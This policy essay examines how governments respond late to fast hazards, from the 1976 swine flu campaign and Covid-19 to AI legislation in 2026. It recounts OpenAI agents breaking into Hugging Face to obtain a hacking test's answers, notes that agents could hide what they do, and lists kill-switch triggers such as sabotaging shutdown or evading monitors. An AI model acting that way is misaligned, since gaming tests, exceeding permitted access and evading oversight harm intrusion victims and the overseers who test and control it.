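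The swine flu campaign is the most useful of the four for thinking about fast hazards. In early 1976 an unusual flu virus infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and by December they had vaccinated more than 40 million Americans. The government had moved from a warning to mass protection in under a year, but no epidemic came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people vaccinated. It may still have been right to prepare, just as someone whose house never burns down may have been right to insure it. But it would have been wiser to store the vaccine and use it only if the virus spread.

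### What a week cost in 2020

Covid-19 is the best-measured case of a delayed response to a fast-growing hazard. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the United States declared a national one six weeks later, on 13 March. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated the effects of an earlier US response in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020).

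Researchers built a model of infection in American counties, with people carrying the virus between counties. They fitted it to reported cases and deaths from 15 March to 3 May to estimate how much social distancing and other measures had slowed the disease in each county. They then ran the model again with the same measures starting a week earlier. About 65,000 people had died by 3 May, and the model gave about 32,000 fewer deaths with the earlier start.

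A preliminary version of the study had estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented 36,000 deaths, or 55%, and that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%. On those estimates, 45% of the deaths would still have occurred with a start one week earlier and 17% with a start two weeks earlier, so each week of delay more than doubled the number of deaths.

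The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry reported a similar result in November 2025. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

These estimates assume that people would have obeyed the same rules just as closely a week earlier. That may be too optimistic, since on 8 March the United States had only about twenty known deaths from the disease. A governor who closed the schools that day would have had to justify it with a forecast. The figures also stop in early May, and some people who escaped the first wave would have caught the virus later, before there was a vaccine. But the estimates are still a serious problem for a general policy of waiting to learn more, because a week of extra information would have had to be very valuable to justify doubling the number of deaths.

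Some places that had recently suffered an epidemic did act sooner. Taiwan, where the related disease SARS had killed dozens of people in 2003, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists at least 124 measures that the government took in the following weeks, many of them through a command centre it had set up after SARS. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020.

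Earlier experience also helped South Korea respond to COVID-19. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015 and exposed a shortage of tests. The country then changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, officials met the companies that could make tests, and they approved the first test on 4 February. American regulators did not let most laboratories use their own tests until the end of February.

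The difference probably came from preparation as well as fear. The earlier epidemics had left behind powers, plans and staff, so officials in 2020 could use an existing procedure. But past experience doesn't fully predict how well a country responds. Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, acted much more slowly than Taiwan, while New Zealand contained COVID-19 well despite having little experience of such epidemics.

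### When a shock leads to a law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected danger on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why such events only sometimes lead to new laws. People must recognise a problem, someone must have a workable proposal ready, and the politics must be favourable. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, but it often closes soon afterwards as attention shifts.

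A British government committee recommended stricter controls on asbestos in 1979, but ministers had not put them into effect by 1982. That year, Yorkshire Television broadcast a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of a cancer caused by asbestos after working with it for only a few months. Gee and Greenberg write that the government responded by carrying out the recommendations, and it added licensing rules and lower exposure limits in 1984. The film contained little that was new to experts, and the leading epidemiologist Richard Doll criticised it as emotional.

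In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that an event is more likely to change policy when organised groups are ready to use it and the harm is plain to see. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and television soon showed pictures of oil-covered birds. Congress had been arguing about oil spills for some fifteen years, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 seventeen months after the spill and left the states' rules in place. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to far less legislation. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already entrenched and could not agree on how much harm the accident had done.

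The response was even faster after a badly made medicine killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children, in the autumn of 1937. A drug safety bill had been before Congress since 1933, and President Roosevelt signed a version of it in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

In all three cases that led to action, people had written the main proposals before the disaster. A shock seems much more likely to get a stalled measure adopted than to prompt a new one.

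### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

AI had its own focusing event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it unprecedented. Two days later, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems.

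| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the broader FRONTIER Act |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax |
| 15 September | The Speaker of the House says the industry can regulate itself |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
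| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 19 November | A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act publishes a revised outline |
| 26 or 27 November | A cyberattack hits Britain's Department for Work and Pensions |
| 30 November | Britain's prime minister calls for an urgent international agreement on AI |
| 4 December | Congress still has no agreed bill |

The two bills of 23 July had different origins. On 4 June, more than a month before the breach, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that became the FRONTIER Act. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill on testing advanced AI dates from 2025. Even the Kill Switch Act was only partly a response to the breach, since Lieu also cited two of Anthropic's models. Kingdon's theory would lead us to expect this mixture of old proposals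 and new urgency.

Congress paid much more attention to AI in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the risks of the companies' products. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported several new bipartisan efforts within a week. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill and cited the recent hacking by AI agents. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry.

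None of the AI proposals in Congress had enough support. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China". Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. In the Senate, which requires 60 votes for most legislation, the Republican whip saw no proposal ready for a vote. The House was about to leave for six weeks. On 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) judged that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone.

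The election gave Democrats control of Congress, but Trump can still veto bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

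AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus by early December on what a final law should contain. Members also disagreed about whether it should override state laws, as Congress once did when it debated oil spills. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

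### The states moved first

State legislatures had passed binding AI laws before the breach. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill on AI safety testing, which the governor vetoed that September. A narrower law passed a year later and took effect in January 2026, about 23 months after the first bill was introduced, without any disaster to speed it up. Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked the governor to veto it.

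Federal opposition can reach into state legislatures, as it did in Utah. A Republican legislator's bill on frontier AI passed a House committee there without dissent. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The legislator then won a primary against a sitting senator with 69.5% of the vote, so supporting the bill does not seem to have hurt him.

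All of these laws came before the Hugging Face breach, so none of them was a response to it. They do show that American legislatures can pass rules for AI before a catastrophe.

### The attack on a British ministry

AI's role in the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is less certain than the attack itself. The department took online services down as a precaution, but benefit and pension payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham then said the government was confirming this, while Downing Street said only that the evidence suggested it. The government did not say what the tools did, who used them, or which agency had reached the conclusion. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber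 Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

The attack may therefore differ in kind from the July breach at Hugging Face, where AI agents acted without instructions to attack anyone. Human criminals in Britain may simply have used AI to work faster.

Some weeks before the attack on the ministry, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that a breach of the country's defences by AI agents was "likely, if not inevitable", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In January the government had admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known weaknesses by 2030. Officials had also repeatedly delayed a plan to protect the wider economy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the recent AI-assisted attacks it had observed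 did not exploit new weaknesses. If the ministry's attackers also used an old weakness, the government had failed to fix a problem it already understood.

Within days, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that he also wants a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government's main cyber security bill, introduced a year before the attack, was still not law.

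### How long each step took

How long a response took after the breach depends largely on what counts as a response. Congress had a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Trump's top technology adviser was following the matter within three. But by 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, there was no binding federal law. Nearly all of the delay so far has been in bringing a bill to a vote.

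The measured lag also depends on which warning is counted as the first. Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to regulate advanced AI in May 2023. If that was the first usable warning, the federal response lag is already 43 months. The delay was partly sensible, though, if his warning was too vague to act on because nobody could have said what the law should require. Since July, members of Congress have had a specific failure to study.

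The executive branch has moved much faster than Congress. According to Lieu's article supporting his bill, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after officials concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu reasonably argues that a trade rule is a poor tool for such an emergency, but the order came a month before the breach and took effect without a new law.

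Legislatures can act quickly too. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after ministers introduced it. Most members agreed that the danger was real and that the government needed new powers. In Washington in 2026, the president denied one of the main dangers, and the Speaker thought that restraint would help China. The long wait for a federal law therefore seems to result more from disagreement than from slow procedure, although the 60-vote rule and a six-week recess helped opponents.

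Johnson's argument about China supports the rivalry view, at least as an account of what politicians believe. Public opinion seems to be less of an obstacle. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

People who favor waiting can reasonably argue that the breach was a good kind of failure to learn from. It did limited damage, investigators reconstructed it within weeks, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. South Korea learned from MERS in a similar way, but it also changed its laws before the next virus came. If American politicians don't do something comparable, the United States will depend on what the companies have learned and on the next failure also being small.

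### What the next year could settle

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and its first months should help show whether slowness or opposition is the main obstacle to a safety law. If both houses pass a safety bill and Trump vetoes it, slow institutions will not be the main reason there is no law. If he would sign a bill but Democrats cannot agree on one, the complaint that institutions are slow and poorly informed will look much stronger. Trump may also change his mind, since the September accord left room for later regulation.

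A year without reported incidents would be harder to interpret, because the companies might have fixed the problem or their agents might have become better at hiding what they do. Reports from outside evaluators would help distinguish the two. A second serious breach of the same kind would be evidence against the view that small failures lead to timely repairs, especially if investigators had already identified the weakness that allowed it.

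After earlier American shocks, the drug law of 1938 took about eight months and the oil spill law of 1990 took seventeen, both with a president willing to sign. If a federal AI law took as long after OpenAI's disclosure, it would pass between roughly March and December 2027. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the faster of the rates the UN panel cites, it would grow fourfold between the disclosure and March and about nineteenfold by December.

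## Rules and institutions for guiding a fast technology

The main remedies for late responses correct different faults, and each has a weakness of its own.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | Politicians put off a measure when its date arrives | Whoever made the rule can often repeal it, and the threshold may be in the wrong place |
| Agency with standing powers | Legislatures act too late, or with an eye on the next election | Officials may misuse the power, fail to use it, or serve the industry |
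| Waiting period between AI generations | Technology outruns the people checking it | Companies can work around it, and foreign rivals need not obey |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders don't know what companies know | Companies control what the evaluators see |
| Incident reporting | Others can't learn from a failure they never hear about | Companies may hide incidents to avoid punishment |
| Review dates | Early rules rest on guesses | A good rule may lapse because legislators are busy |
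| Body for future generations | The unborn have no vote | It can usually advise but not compel |

### Deciding in advance

A trigger rule is a decision made in advance to apply a set measure once something crosses a stated threshold. It suits a society that intends to act but keeps postponing. The two-person group in the earlier example planned to wait for 14, then took 10 when the time came. If they could have bound themselves to the plan when they made it, they would have got 14.

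Governments have tried such rules on their own budgets. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded it. Congress loosened the limits in 1987 and replaced the scheme in 1990. The deficit that year was about $221 billion, against an original limit of $36 billion.

Switzerland's "debt brake" has lasted longer. In 2001, 85% of voters approved adding it to the constitution. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019, though Swiss finances might have improved anyway. Parliament cannot drop the rule without another referendum, whereas Congress could drop its own with an ordinary vote. Anthropic's old pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards was weaker still, because the company could, and did, repeal it alone.

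In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest thresholds beyond which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they want the government to prepare now and act only if it has to.

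Choosing what to measure is hard. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Operations are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to danger as methods improve. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by an equally capable model that needs only 0.75 × 10²⁶, which the law would not cover.

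A threshold based on tests of ability avoids this problem, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. Then 18 of the 26 delays it causes are needless. If a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous release does 50, the test prevents 400 units of harm and causes 18, so it is well worth using. If a dangerous release does only 2 units of harm, the test prevents 16 units and still causes 18, so it does slightly more harm than good.

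Trigger rules may also help rivals cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students mostly cooperated only when they knew where the danger began. A legal threshold backed by penalties would at least give companies a limit they all know, though it can't show where the danger begins.

### Handing the decision to an agency

A legislature can also give a decision to officials who don't face elections. Independent central banks are the best-studied example. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government struggles to keep a promise of low inflation. It is later tempted to let prices rise to create jobs. People foresee this and raise their wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Officials with secure posts can keep the promise more easily.

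Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no sign of slower growth. But a year earlier, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found that legal independence made no visible difference to inflation in developing countries, while how often governments replaced the head of the bank did. Adam Posen argued that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation could explain both the independence and the low inflation in rich countries.

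Even if independence works for central banks, an AI agency would have a harder job. A central bank can aim at one number, sees new figures every month, and can reverse an interest-rate decision at its next meeting. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and no agency could recall a model that anyone can download.

White argues in *Technocratic Myopia* that short-termism in expert bodies may also have its own causes in how they justify their authority, what they count as knowledge and how they organise their work. One can imagine an agency neglecting a danger it can't yet measure because its reputation rests on measurable results.

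Independent institutions can still respond slowly, as the US Federal Reserve did to rising inflation in 2021. American inflation reached 5% that May, but the Fed expected the rise to be temporary and didn't raise interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was above 8%. The delay probably came from an honest forecasting mistake rather than shortsightedness. An AI agency would have to make much harder forecasts.

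### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give standing powers to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act would cover a system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. For a system offered to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year for the act to apply. The department would have 90 days after the law passed to write detailed rules.

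Companies would have to keep the ability to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable one of its capabilities or shut it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow the department to order these steps. They include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also include unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage.

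Before issuing an order, the Homeland Security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Orders would have to be proportionate, so they might begin with a limit on one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, because officials would have no direct access to its servers. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and later go to a federal appeals court, but asking would not suspend the order.

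The fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same fine would take about 15% of each day's revenue. The fines may therefore do the least to deter the companies with the most powerful systems.

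The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that the operator offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was still unreleased.

Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, told Reason that the government would be very unlikely to use a kill-switch power quickly enough to solve a real emergency, and far more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The article blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry.

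The worry about misuse is the more serious one. Court review and proportionate orders would limit misuse, but the president can fire the secretary at will, which makes the secretary's power quite unlike a central bank's. A president could press the secretary to use it against a company he disliked, or not to use it because he thought the danger was a hoax. The drone comparison is weaker, since the bill does not require companies to get approval before they release a model.

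On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before Congress ended its term on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The FRONTIER Act mainly addresses the lack of information about advanced AI. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have duties that vary with their size, including publishing information about their models, planning how to manage risk, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents.

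The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The earlier June draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, but left states free to regulate how people use them.

Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported that draft, argued in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of fifty state laws would make America fall behind China. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that states had protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation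 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Amodei opposed that freeze, saying AI was moving too fast for one. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes his warning that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's current view that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that meeting them should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

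A company that operates in every state can often satisfy all the laws by meeting the strictest one, so complying with fifty laws need not cost fifty times as much as complying with one. It costs much more if the laws conflict. A federal ceiling would prevent states from correcting what Congress had missed, and such mistakes matter more when the technology changes quickly. Illinois, for example, will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Under a ceiling, no other state could improve on the idea. A federal floor also has a drawback, since it lets the most worried large state set policy for the whole country.

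Large companies influence state laws too. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) cites the journalist Rebecca Kern, who says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. A federal law based on those laws would therefore meet less resistance from the industry. The weaker resistance may be a sign of regulatory capture or of companies accepting reasonable rules, and readers can't always tell which from the text of a law.

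Companies' lobbying is better evidence of the rules they would accept than their public statements are. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the law that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

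Neither side had won by early December. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, allow federal officials to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not published the text of a bill by 26 November.

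The original bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted by AP, thinks Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers issues such as child safety and electricity costs. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that incident reporting and kill switches could attract veto-proof majorities, though he is less sure of them than of tighter controls on chip exports.

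### Making each generation wait

A government that cannot act faster can try to slow the technology. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a wider requirement that companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The most unusual proposal is the speed limit, which would make a company wait after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Safety work would be exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a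 nuclear reactor.

Suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to build and that nobody can start on the next until the wait is over. With a 75-day wait, a generation takes 195 days, so progress continues at

120/195 = 62%

of its former pace. The effect grows if AI makes the work faster. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that new models had been arriving every three to four months, and that automated research might cut this to one or two.

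| Length of the wait | Generations a year, if each takes 120 days to build | Generations a year, if each takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 75 days | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 |

If AI made the work four times faster, a 90-day wait would bring progress back to the pace shown in the table for work without the AI speedup or any wait. A 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, however fast the work became. The control rod is therefore a good comparison, because the wait has little effect on a slow process but greatly slows one that is running out of control.

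But the wait would rarely bind fully. While the new model stood idle, staff could design its successor themselves or with the help of the previous model. If b is the share of the wait that really delays the work, T the time a generation takes and W the length of the wait, the pace falls to

T/(T + b × W)

With b at one half, the pace in the first example falls only to 76%, and with b at one fifth, to 89%.

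Companies could also weaken the rule by describing ordinary research as safety work, or by improving a model in many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable". Or they might make the same progress in fewer generations by improving each one more. An agency would need people inside the companies to notice any of this.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. METR's findings give his view some support. After Anthropic let METR assess it, METR reported in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a generation that takes 120 days would have taken 240 without that help, a company that waited the full 75 days would take 195 days, still less than a company that used no AI.

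Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A pause would give a slow legislature more time than the wait under Amodei's rule, but the public would lose more of the technology's benefits. Amodei's rule would let a hospital use a new model from the first day and delay only the model's use in building more capable ones. The public would still lose some benefits because the next model would arrive a couple of months late.

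A stronger objection is that rivals abroad might not follow the rule. Suppose a Chinese company ignored it and also built a generation every 120 days. An American company that waited 75 days per generation would lose that much of its lead each time. A six-month lead would last about 16 months and a twelve-month lead about 31. These leads could last longer if the Chinese company copies American models, because it would slow down when American companies do, or they could end sooner if it has hidden some of its progress.

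Amodei's answer is to slow China by restricting its access to chips, and he supports three bills that would do this. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. If such controls failed, waiting would require either an agreement with China or a willingness to give up part of the lead over China.

Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the power such a law would create. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials in charge of it, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. The second point is less convincing for a required wait than for paperwork requirements, because the wait would fall on the leading companies and leave a small one free to catch up. But an agency that could double one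 company's wait without changing its rival's could decide which of them won. Fixed waits that apply equally to every company, with published reasons for any extension, would make such favoritism harder.

### Finding out what companies know

Any of these rules will fail if officials don't know what is happening inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, who would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. A trigger rule would need figures like METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, which nobody could have calculated from public information.

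Written reports are easier to manipulate than on-site evaluations. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. An evaluator who works among the engineers can compare the report with what they do, if the company allows it. So far, companies have given evaluators less access than they promised.

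Overseers who work closely with a company can become reluctant to challenge it. Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks, and after the crash of 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported that its staff had deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Evaluators may be even more cautious when a company invites them in and can send them away. A law could help by guaranteeing their access, requiring that they be paid from a common fund and protecting their right to publish.

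Evaluators also can't report dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could let companies carry on as before with official approval. Their argument is a good reason to distrust safety certificates, but a weaker reason to do without evaluators, who can still notice a missing safeguard or an incident that a company has kept quiet.

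Incident reporting spreads the lessons of a failure beyond the company that had it. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had the same limit, but shortened it to 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter limit is much better suited to AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a company that took the full 15 days could report such an attack long after it ended.

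Aviation may offer a model for getting honest reports. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The Kill Switch Act would instead send reports to the department that can fine a company or shut down its product, which gives the company a reason to decide that an incident doesn't qualify. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing, which produced some of the most useful warnings of 2026. A second channel for near misses, run by a body with no power to punish, would address both problems.

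Because early rules rest on guesses, legislators can also give them a review date. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft's requirement for audits every six months and its freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Congress would have had to revisit the subject, which addresses the complaint that bad rules last for decades.

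Three years is a long time to wait for a review, though, if a danger doubles every few months. A rule with an expiry date also lapses if legislators do nothing, and they may fail to act for unrelated reasons. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down the government, and Congress revived it only in November. A safer approach would be to let a protective rule continue by default, review it every year, and allow an agency to adjust the technical details between reviews. A freeze on state laws should still expire by default, because it prevents states from correcting mistakes.

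Small trials are another way to learn before making a rule permanent. Writing for the Oxford Martin School, Jaakko Kuosmanen recommends testing policies in controlled settings and notes that Finland included such experiments in its government programme. A regulator could try two kinds of audit on different companies for six months and compare the findings. Because there are so few leading developers, the results would only be suggestive.

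### Bodies for future generations

Several countries have created institutions to represent people not yet born. Alemanno, in *Long-term Risks and Future Generations*, sees growing interest in these institutions but says such efforts remain on the margins of government. He thinks a new office or procedure is not enough to make officials act on the interests of future people.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members of parliament respond to a report on the future that the government produces once each parliamentary term. They also study new technologies and have published long surveys of those that might transform society. The committee seldom handles bills. This helps explain why it has survived, but also why it is hard to name a law that resulted from its work.

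Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The law also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what these bodies do and make recommendations. Public bodies must follow the recommendations or explain why not, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than a billion pounds. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, although a public inquiry had supported it. The first minister gave the cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition.

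Israel's commission had more influence over laws but did not last. The Knesset, the country's parliament, created it in 2001 and let it demand information from ministries and comment on bills, which gave it some power to delay them. Some members came to resent this interference. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it abolished the post in 2010. Legislators may tolerate advice about the future more easily than a body that can delay their bills, though three cases are too few to establish this.

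Bodies that represent future generations are poorly suited to a danger that may arrive within three years, since most of the people it would harm can already vote. They also work slowly. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, for example, publishes a main report only once every five years.

Parliamentary committees for the future could help by learning about a technology before anyone needs to legislate. Finland's committee questioned GPT-3, an early language model, at a hearing in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Politicians who have spent years on such issues may recognise a real warning sooner than colleagues who have not. To be useful against a fast hazard, though, such a committee would need the right to publish a warning at any time and to make a minister answer it within weeks.
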